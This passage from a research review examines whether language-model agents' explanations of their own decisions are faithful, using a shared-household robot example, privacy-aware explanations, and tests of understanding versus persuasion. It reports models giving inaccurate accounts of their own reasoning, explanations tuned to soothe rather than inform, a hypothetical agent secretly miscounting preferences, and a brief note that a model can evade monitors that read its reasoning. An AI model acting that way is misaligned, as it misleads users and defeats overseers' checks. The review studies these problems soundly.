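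Changing one fact in a text should sometimes change others. If Ben had no guests, Cal would not have offered to lend him chairs. To account for this, Toker and colleagues write down a causal model of how the facts in a text depend on each other. They change one fact, work out what follows from it, keep all other influences fixed, and have a language model write the new text. In the flat example, one could remove only Ben's request, or also remove everything it led others to write. These edits test different things, so anyone reporting the result has to say which one they used.

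### Asking the model what would have changed its choice

Ana could instead ask the assistant, "What would have had to be different for you to choose 7 am?" *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested how well seven models answer such questions. The models used two to four facts to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, a house cost more than $1.5 million, or a patient had heart disease. The researchers collected each model's answer for every combination of facts, so they knew exactly where its answers changed. They then asked the model to alter each case so that its own answer would flip, and gave it the altered case in a new conversation to check whether it did.

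When the prompt asked only for a change that would work, the models nearly always found one. On the income questions, 97% of their changes flipped the answer. But the changes were usually much bigger than necessary, and across all the tests only about 3% were the smallest possible. For example, to turn a cheap house into an expensive one, OpenAI's o3 often described the largest house the test allowed.

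When the prompt asked for the smallest change, the models changed too little. On the income questions, only 36% of their changes now flipped the answer. Across all the tests, about 15% of the changes were the smallest that worked. The researchers reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91% of its failed changes failed under every wording, so unstable predictions do not explain the failures.

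In the flat, an answer of the first kind might be "I would have chosen 7 am if Ben had no guests, power were free in the morning and you had an exam." This is probably true, but Ana would learn almost nothing from it about what mattered. An answer of the second kind might be "if Ben's guests were coming at ten past eight", which is precise but probably false. The cleaning robot could calculate that it would have chosen 7 am if the chance of finishing on time were above 70%, but a language model without such a calculation has to guess what would have changed its choice.

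Larger models are better at guessing which edits to a text will change their own answers, according to Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*. They had ten models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, judge film reviews and decide whether one sentence follows from another. Each model then tried to edit the text so that its own answer would change. The share of edits that succeeded rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

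Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success. The two results are compatible because Kalyvas and colleagues included very small models, and because changing "terrible" to "great" in a review is easier than finding the exact price at which an answer changes. The gain from size also cannot continue for long, since six doublings would add 72 points.

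When Kalyvas and colleagues told a model to identify the main reasons for its answer before editing the text, its edits were smaller and more often changed the words that people had marked as important. But the edits flipped the answer less often. Because these explanations looked better but were less faithful, a developer who judged them by reading alone would pick the wrong prompt. Keeping the original answer and the request for an edit in one conversation gave the most faithful results in 12 of 20 comparisons.

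### Evidence that explanations are informative

Stated reasons may be imperfect and still tell people something. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether a model's explanation of one answer helps an observer predict its answer to a similar question. They used 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and 7,000 pairs of questions. Five other language models acted as observers and made each prediction with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

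gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, an explanation that raised accuracy from 70% to 79% would score 0.09/0.30, or 30%. Every model's explanations helped, with gains from 11% to 37%.

Much of this help did not depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the average gain for the best models in each family was 28% to 33%. Self-explanations added another 2 to 4 percentage points. A model therefore seems to know something about its own decisions that outsiders don't, but the neighbour who read the chat could provide most of the same help.

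Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, a car had to hit either four men or four women, and would hit the men if it drove straight on. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing a principle of not intervening. When the researchers swapped the men and women, so that driving straight on would hit the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

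That example came from a set of moral dilemmas, where the average gain was only 6%, compared with 43% for questions about diabetes. Choosing between housemates is more like the dilemmas, so the overall average may overstate the gain for a shared assistant. The same swap would be a good test in the flat. If the assistant's stated reason is that guests matter more than sleep, it should still choose 2 am when Ana has the guests and Ben is the light sleeper.

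### An argument against such tests

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing tests of faithfulness do not suit language models' explanations of themselves. The same prompt can produce different answers, and tiny changes, such as removing a comma, can alter an answer for no good reason. A model may also ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training, so that removing a fact does not change the answer. They add that edited text may look unnatural or contain patterns that influence the model.

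These are good objections to a test that runs each version once. Repeated runs measure randomness, and rewordings measure sensitivity to trivial changes. Mayne, Kang and colleagues also estimated how much randomness limited their scores. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always predicted the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 78%, while the model's explanations produced a gain of 36%. Randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall. Their questions came from real data, which avoids most of the problem of unnatural edits.

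If a model relies on knowledge from training rather than on the facts its explanation credits, its answer may stay the same when those facts are removed. This is a problem for the explanation more than for the test. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an unchanged answer can itself count as evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. In the flat, the assistant might choose 2 am because it already assumes that night-time power is cheap. If it then said it chose 2 am because Cal asked for it, the explanation would be false, and Ana might blame Cal.

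The objections show that passing the test proves less than failing it. A choice can change after an edit because of the edit's wording, and an explanation can name the right message but be wrong about why it mattered. Herrewijnen and colleagues want explanations to help people act, and they accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful one. Their own proposal therefore needs some test of faithfulness, and the objections are better used to improve that test.

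### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, though a model can reach its answer in a different way from the one it writes out. This reasoning still looks like better evidence than an explanation written afterwards, because it could have caused the answer.

Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Chain*, tested this with tasks in which the written steps fully determine the answer. In one, a model marks a chemistry exam by filling in a list of true-or-false items and adding up the points. The researchers changed an entry in the list and had the model finish the task again. If the list had determined the mark, the new mark would have matched the edited list.

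The researchers tested twelve models on four tasks. On three of the tasks, the share of cases in which a model's answer matched its steps fell by an average of 18 to 24 percentage points when the answer had to match both before and after the researchers edited those steps. When the largest model, Qwen3-235B, traced a short computer program step by step, its answer matched its original steps 74% of the time, but matched both before and after the edit only 16% of the time. It had apparently worked out the answer directly from the program.

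Telling models to treat the edited steps as the ultimate truth did not reliably help. For a smaller Qwen model, the share of cases that passed both checks rose from 52% to 63% on the chemistry task but fell from 31% to 21% on a fact-checking task. The researchers switched off the Qwen models' built-in reasoning mode, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

A model may also be able to keep its real reasons out of what it writes. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Google's safety report for the model of that name, notes that when the model has a motive to evade monitors that read its reasoning, it often can, though evading them makes it worse at hard tasks.

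### Making the stated reasons the real ones

One remedy is to have a separate program write the explanation from the figures that decided the choice. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) describes a group of language models that only put fixed scores into words for different audiences. The scores come from SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that such models can still exaggerate, omit or invent causes, and recommend a fixed output format and a checking step. In the flat, a program could check every name and number in the message to Ana against the robot's record. But if a language model picked 2 am straight from the chat, there are no such figures, and a separate program's explanation would be a guess.

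Anyone who can run the agent again can check its explanations by changing the input. *From Features to Actions* (2026) notes that developers rarely build such checks into agents' work. One obstacle is the number of runs needed. In the example above, testing three messages to explain one cleaning time took 400 runs. The household could save the test for disputed choices, or run it on a sample of old conversations each month.

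The test also reveals more about the model's general behavior than about its choice on a particular night. The counts above imply that between 49 and 69 of the 80 runs that chose 2 am depended on Ben's message, but nothing shows which ones. The assistant could honestly tell Ana that Ben's message usually makes a large difference, but not that it decided the matter last night.

The most reliable remedy is to have an ordinary program make the decision instead of the language model. The model would read the chat and fill in a table of what each time is worth to each person, and the program would add up the values and choose. Somov and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which models passed their written steps to an external tool that worked out the answer. The mismatch after edits fell below 3 percentage points in most cases. Some small models still failed to copy the steps correctly,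 so the program should show the table it used.

The problem would return if a separate language model argued for each housemate. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) cites evidence that models playing a role drift towards their own default positions, and that groups of them converge more strongly than groups of people. A transcript could therefore show the model arguing for Ana giving way when Ana would not have.

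With a fixed rule and a table, the gains and losses explain the choice exactly, as they did for the robot. One still has to test how the language model filled in the table, since it might have given Ben a 5 for 7 am because of his tone. This is easier than testing an explanation of the whole choice, because one can remove or reword a message and see which values change, even when the choice stays the same.

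## Telling each person and testing whether it helps

Even when the robot knows exactly what determined its choice, it must decide how much to tell Ana. Ben and Cal may ask about the same night, and what the robot tells one person can reach the others.

Kraus and colleagues want an agent to give each person the explanation that will satisfy them most. It should consider the decision, that person's preferences, other people's preferences and the circumstances, as well as fairness, envy and privacy. In their example, Bob is upset that a shared taxi will drop Alice off before him. The system could tell him any of these things:

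- Alice's destination is on his way and adds only 5 minutes to his trip.
- Dropping him off first would add 15 minutes to hers.
- Alice teaches at eight and would be late.
- Alice is paying $30, while he is paying $25.
- Sharing the taxi saves him $10.

The delays and the class help explain the order of the stops. The saving is a reason to share a taxi, but Bob would presumably save about as much if he got out first, so by Lipton's standard it does not answer his question, although it may please him most. Telling him about the class would help answer it, but Alice may not want a stranger to know where she will be at eight.

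Kraus and colleagues suggest that the system generate several explanations and use a trained model to predict which one the user will like best. Such a system could easily learn to mention the $10 every time. It would be safer to first discard every reason that played no part in the choice, then consider what the person would like to hear. The robot could then choose whether to give Ana points or percentages, but it would still have to tell her the rule that led it to decide against her.

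### What an answer gives away

If the robot tells Ana that Ben's and Cal's preferences outweighed hers, it reveals what both of them wanted. Some scheduling programs routinely reveal preferences this way. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes one that explains a staff schedule by listing the policies an alternative would break. If someone asks about giving Howard a day shift, the program replies that the agent must assign Yanni her preferred shift, which tells whoever asked what Yanni prefers.

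Saying "the others" instead of giving names works in a large group but hides little in a household of three. *Privacy-Aware Explanations for Team Formation* (Georgara, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Sierra, 2022) judges an explanation by what the listener can infer from it. In its example, a program sorts a class into project teams, and a student, Beth, asks why she is with Jack and not Alex. If the program replies that a team with Alex would have less diverse personalities, Beth can infer something about both classmates. The paper proposes a checking program that simulates how an explanation would change the listener's beliefs. It rejects the explanation if the listener would become too confident of a private fact, for example more than 50% sure.

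The same calculation works in the flat. Suppose the limit is 60%, and Ana thinks Ben and Cal each have a 50% chance of preferring 2 am to 7 am, independently of each other. The robot tells her only that the others' wishes outweighed hers. At least one of them must then have preferred 2 am, which leaves three equally likely possibilities. Ben preferred 2 am in two of them, and so did Cal, so her estimate for each rises from 50% to 67%, which is over the limit. With ten other housemates, each estimate would stay very close to 50%.

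A fuller answer reveals more about the others' preferences. If the robot adds that it would have chosen 7 am had it left out either of them, Ana can work out that both preferred 2 am, because neither one's gain alone was enough to outweigh her loss.

Saying nothing would not protect Ben and Cal either. Ana knows that the robot adds up everyone's values, so she can already tell from a 2 am clean that somebody else's values outweighed hers. When the robot checks an answer for privacy, it should count only what the answer reveals beyond what she could already work out.

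*An Information-Flow Perspective on Explainability Requirements* (2025) formalizes such leaks, with privacy requirements that cover indirect channels as well as direct access to private facts. A prototype can check whether a system with up to several thousand states meets both these requirements and requirements to explain itself. A developer could use it to find conflicts between the two before anyone lives with the robot.

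### Keeping to public facts

Vasileiou, Xu and Yeoh (2023), in *A Logic-Based Framework for Explainable Agent Scheduling Problems*, describe a program that records which facts each person is allowed to see. An explanation is a set of facts that implies the result and contains nothing unnecessary. Its privacy loss is the number of those facts that the person asking isn't allowed to see. The program picks the explanation with the smallest loss.

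In the example, Thanos wants only morning or afternoon shifts. On Tuesday, Rose has the morning shift and Vicky has the afternoon shift because their wishes carry more weight than his. The program finds two explanations. One is that only one person can work each shift and Rose has the morning. The other is that the same limit applies and Vicky has the afternoon. Thanos may see Rose's information but not Vicky's, so the loss is 0 for the first explanation and 1 for the second, and the program tells him about Rose.

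This is hard on Rose, who gets the blame because her information is less private, although Vicky was just as much in Thanos's way. The answer is also incomplete, since Rose's morning shift does not explain why he could not have the afternoon. And a simple count of private facts treats a taste for late mornings the same as a medical condition.

The researchers also asked 60 people to imagine that a scheduler had not met their wish and to choose between two explanations. One named another employee and gave that person's private constraint as the reason. The other cited only a public rule, and 83.4% of participants chose it. Of those, 54% were satisfied with it, 22% were indifferent and 24% were unsatisfied. Asked about such explanations in general, 88% of participants said they should contain only public information.

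People in this study clearly did not want to hear about a colleague's private business. But a public rule such as "only one person can work each shift" applies equally to Thanos and Rose, so it cannot explain why she got the morning and he did not. The weights, which depend on seniority in the example, do explain it, and a company could publish them without revealing anybody's wishes. The study did not offer participants this kind of explanation. The robot could give Ana one by telling her the household's rule, the equal weights and the price of power at each hour, all of which she may already know.

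When some private facts remain, Vasileiou and colleagues suggest removing them or masking the names before the person sees the explanation. If the program removes Rose's shift, only the general rule is left, and that rule alone doesn't imply the result. A shortened answer should therefore say that it is incomplete. The robot could tell Ana, "There was another reason, which I have agreed to keep private." This is still honest, but substituting a harmless reason that played no part in the decision would not be.

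### Who minds being named

Evidence about naming people in explanations comes mainly from systems that recommend music or outings to groups. In *Someone really wanted that song but it was not me!*, Najafian, Inel and Tintarev (2020) asked 200 people about explanations for songs recommended to groups of three. An explanation could include names, ratings and a remark about which members had strong opinions. All three started switched off, and participants switched on whatever they were comfortable sharing. The table shows how many kept each item hidden.

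| Situation | Names | Ratings | Personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone got their preferred song | 32% | 26% | 44% |
| The participant did not | 46% | 30% | 48% |
| The two acquaintances did not | 51% | 37% | 47% |

People hid significantly more in both situations where tastes conflicted. They hid names most often when they had got their way and their acquaintances had not, which is Ben's and Cal's position. The figures probably overstate how much people chose to hide, because anyone who left the settings alone counted as hiding everything. Even so, about half the participants were willing to show names in that situation.

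In a later dissertation, *User Modeling for Privacy-preserving Explanations in Group Recommendations*, Najafian (2023) found that people generally preferred short, encouraging explanations, but that more detail seemed useful when the group disagreed. Some participants were glad to see their friends' ratings, while one called it "sort of privacy violation". Disagreement therefore makes the problem worse, because the person who lost wants more detail just when the others want to share less. When people state a wish, the robot should ask what it may repeat, before anybody has lost out.

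People could also rank their reasons by how private they are. *PACCART* (Di Scala and Yolum, 2023) describes a software agent that argues for its user in disputes over shared content, such as a group photo. It starts with the arguments its user minds revealing least. When those run out, it either moves on to more private ones or gives up. With four levels and a 75% chance of continuing each time, the agent has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of being willing to use the most private level.

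In the flat, Cal might let the robot say that he prefers nights, then that power is cheaper at night, and only as a last resort that he is short of money. A PACCART agent that refuses to reveal more loses the dispute, so its user keeps their privacy but doesn't get the outcome they wanted. The cleaning robot can give Cal's wish full weight without telling anybody the reason. But his housemates cannot check a reason they never hear, so he could exaggerate it more easily.

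### Answers that fit together

Different people need different answers about the same system. *Holistic Explainable AI (H-XAI)* (Lakkaraju, Valluru and Srivastava, 2025) gives the example of software that assesses loans. An applicant may ask whether a smaller loan would have succeeded, a data scientist may ask which features matter on average, and a regulator may ask whether the software favours some groups. No single method answers all three questions.

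The housemates' questions differ too, and correct answers can appear to conflict. The robot tells Ana that it rejected 7 am partly because of Ben's guests. If Ben asks why it did not clean at 9 pm, it should tell him that his guests made no difference. When Ana and Ben compare these answers, one will look like a lie. The robot can prevent this by naming the rejected time in each answer, as in "compared with 9 pm, your guests made no difference".

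Answers can also mislead without contradicting each other. The robot could truthfully tell Ben that it would have cleaned at 7 am if he had not made his request, and tell Cal the same about his. Each might think that his request alone had decided the time. The robot should add that it would also have cleaned at 7 am if the other person had not made his request.

A developer can test a set of answers for contradictions by checking whether a single rule, with one set of weights, values and forecasts, makes them all true. Suppose the robot tells Ana that everybody counts equally and tells Cal that his wishes count for more because he pays for the power. No set of weights makes both answers true. An agent that writes every answer from the same record is unlikely to make this mistake, but a language model that words each answer separately might.

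Consistent answers create a privacy problem because people can combine them. Suppose the robot protects Ben and Cal's privacy by telling Ana only that together they gained 8 points. If she tells Ben, who knows that he gained 4, he can work out that Cal also gained 4. The robot therefore has to check what the housemates could learn by sharing their answers, as well as what each answer reveals.

### Satisfaction and understanding

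The easiest way to test an explanation is to ask people whether they like it. *Explaining Preference-Driven Schedules* (2022) reports that employees at the bank J.P. Morgan preferred a program's explanations of work schedules to explanations written by people. Employees may be more likely to read explanations they prefer, but this preference does not show that they understood the schedules any better. The driving studies by Nashed and colleagues also relied on people's own judgments of what would help.

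People's satisfaction with an explanation depends partly on the outcome. In one of Najafian's experiments, people were more satisfied when everyone liked the song or when it was their own favourite. Whether people want to complain is closer than satisfaction to what they might do, but Zehtabi and colleagues found that an answer with almost no information can reduce that wish.

People's reports of how well they understand are also unreliable, so it is better to test their knowledge as well. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) measured both reported and actual understanding of group recommendations. More detailed explanations improved neither, but the rule for combining people's preferences had a significant effect on both. A household that wants to understand its robot may therefore gain more from a rule that is easy to follow than from more detailed explanations of a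 difficult one.

### Predicting what the agent will do

Another test is whether people can predict the agent's actions. Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) used it in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* to compare two ways of describing a whole policy. Participants saw an agent's position in a maze and a branching diagram of its policy, and had to predict its next move. A complete diagram gave a move for every situation. A contrastive one gave a move only where the agent differed from a simple policy participants had memorized, and marked the rest as the same.

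Each of the 51 participants answered eight questions, which covered every combination of short and long diagrams. Long diagrams had about twice as many endpoints as short ones. The researchers mainly measured speed, because most answers were correct.

| Complete diagram | Contrastive diagram | Faster | Seemed easier | Correct with complete | Correct with contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | Short | No clear difference | Complete | 86% | 80% |
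| Short | Long | Complete | Complete | 83% | 72% |
| Long | Short | No clear difference | No clear difference | 84% | 92% |
| Long | Long | Complete | No clear difference | 90% | 80% |

None of the differences in accuracy was significant, and the contrastive diagrams never did significantly better on any measure, even when they were half the length. The extra step of applying the memorized policy may have slowed participants down. Forgetting the policy does not explain the result, since 98% of them answered a question about it correctly halfway through that part of the study. The researchers excluded 36 people who failed the practice questions, so the general public might find both kinds of diagram harder than the participants did.

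This result does not count against answering Ana's question with a comparison. The contrastive diagrams showed where two policies differed but not why, and the researchers chose the policy used for comparison without asking what participants had expected. The study is more relevant to how the robot should describe its routine. "The same as last month, except when Ben has guests" is short, but Ana has to remember last month's routine. A complete seven-line timetable may be easier to use.

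Prediction also misses much of what Ana needs to know. She could correctly predict that the robot will clean at 2 am every night without knowing why it does so or whether it is following the household's rule.

A more demanding test is whether people notice when a choice does not serve their interests, as in Sukkerd and colleagues' study of delivery routes. For a shared agent, researchers have to ask each person both whether the choice was the best one for them and whether it followed the agreed rule. For the 2 am clean, Ana should answer no to the first question and yes to the second. If researchers asked only the first, they could not tell whether she understood that the robot was also serving other people.

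### When people follow an explanation

Orner, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions of Agents in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested explanations in games where players have reasons both to cooperate and to compete. Their program simulates many ways a game could continue and produces three kinds of explanation:

- how well each player can expect to do after a given move,
- what the other players will probably do next,
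- how closely each pair of players' results rise and fall together, as a correlation from −1 to 1.

The last of these shows who is likely to be a friend or an enemy. Calculated from the housemates' values for the three cleaning times, it would be about −0.99 for Ana and Ben and −0.47 for Ana and Cal. Ana would learn that what suits her rarely suits Ben. She might also start to see him as an opponent, although they disagree only about cleaning and the figure doesn't measure how much either of them stands to lose.

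In the first study, 23 people looked at positions in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers compete for control of Europe. They rated two possible moves before and after reading an explanation. With all three kinds of explanation together, 65% became more willing to play the move the program predicted would work better, and 57% became less willing to play the other. In 41% of cases, people also said they better understood how their preferred move would affect friends and enemies.

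The second study used a game about three robbers who exchange private messages and then accuse or clear one another. The 33 participants, all computer science graduate students, chose which of two messages a player should send. After they read an explanation, their answers moved towards the message with the higher expected payoff in 73% of cases and away from it in 5%. They said they understood the messages' influence better in only 30% of cases.

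Orner and colleagues count these changes as improvements. But the explanations always favoured the option the program rated higher, so someone who understood the game and someone who just trusted the program would have given the same answers. In the second study, the researchers also excluded five people who said they had not understood the explanations. To separate understanding from trust, the researchers could have included some explanations based on bad forecasts. People who understood the game should follow those less often.

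### Information or persuasion

Kraus and colleagues value explanations partly because they may keep people satisfied with systems whose decisions make some of them unhappy. One can object that this describes persuasion. If the robot's choice was unfair to Ana and its explanation stops her from complaining, she loses both her sleep and her chance to get the choice changed. A manufacturer that measured success by counting complaints would see this as an improvement.

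But without an explanation, Ana can hardly contest the choice, because she would not know the robot's forecasts or the weights it used. An explanation that changes her mind is also not always a bad sign. If she had not known about Ben's guests, hearing about them might give her a good reason to accept the result.

An explanation that informs people, rather than merely persuading them, should therefore make them more willing to accept sound choices and less willing to accept faulty ones. To test this, researchers need to include both kinds of choice. In the faulty cases, the agent might secretly count one person twice, changing the result. The following figures are invented and assume equal numbers of sound and faulty choices.

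| What people read | Object to sound choices | Object to faulty choices | Object overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A soothing message | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| An informative explanation | 20% | 70% | 45% |

The message and the explanation would look equally good in a study with only sound choices, and the message would look better in a study that counted all complaints. Only the gap between the first two columns shows that people learned nothing from the message. The explanation would also have to be faithful to produce that gap, because nobody could spot the double counting if the agent reported equal weights.

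Researchers could also ask Ana what the robot got wrong, then rerun the calculation with her correction. Correcting the forecast of her sleep at 2 am would not change the result, but correcting the estimate of how often a 7 am clean finishes on time could. People who have understood an explanation should more often raise objections that, if true, would change the result.

Neither measure settles what to do when the robot has followed the household's rule and Ana thinks the rule is unfair. Researchers have no correct answer to compare hers with. They could record whether she accepts the choice, then show her everything the first explanation left out, including that protecting the worst-off person would have meant choosing 7 am. If she no longer accepts the choice, she had accepted it partly because of what the first explanation left out.

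Such a test should also include the people who benefited. Ben and Cal have no reason of their own to complain about a 2 am clean. But if the robot had secretly counted Ben twice, Cal could notice and help Ana, provided his explanation showed the weights.
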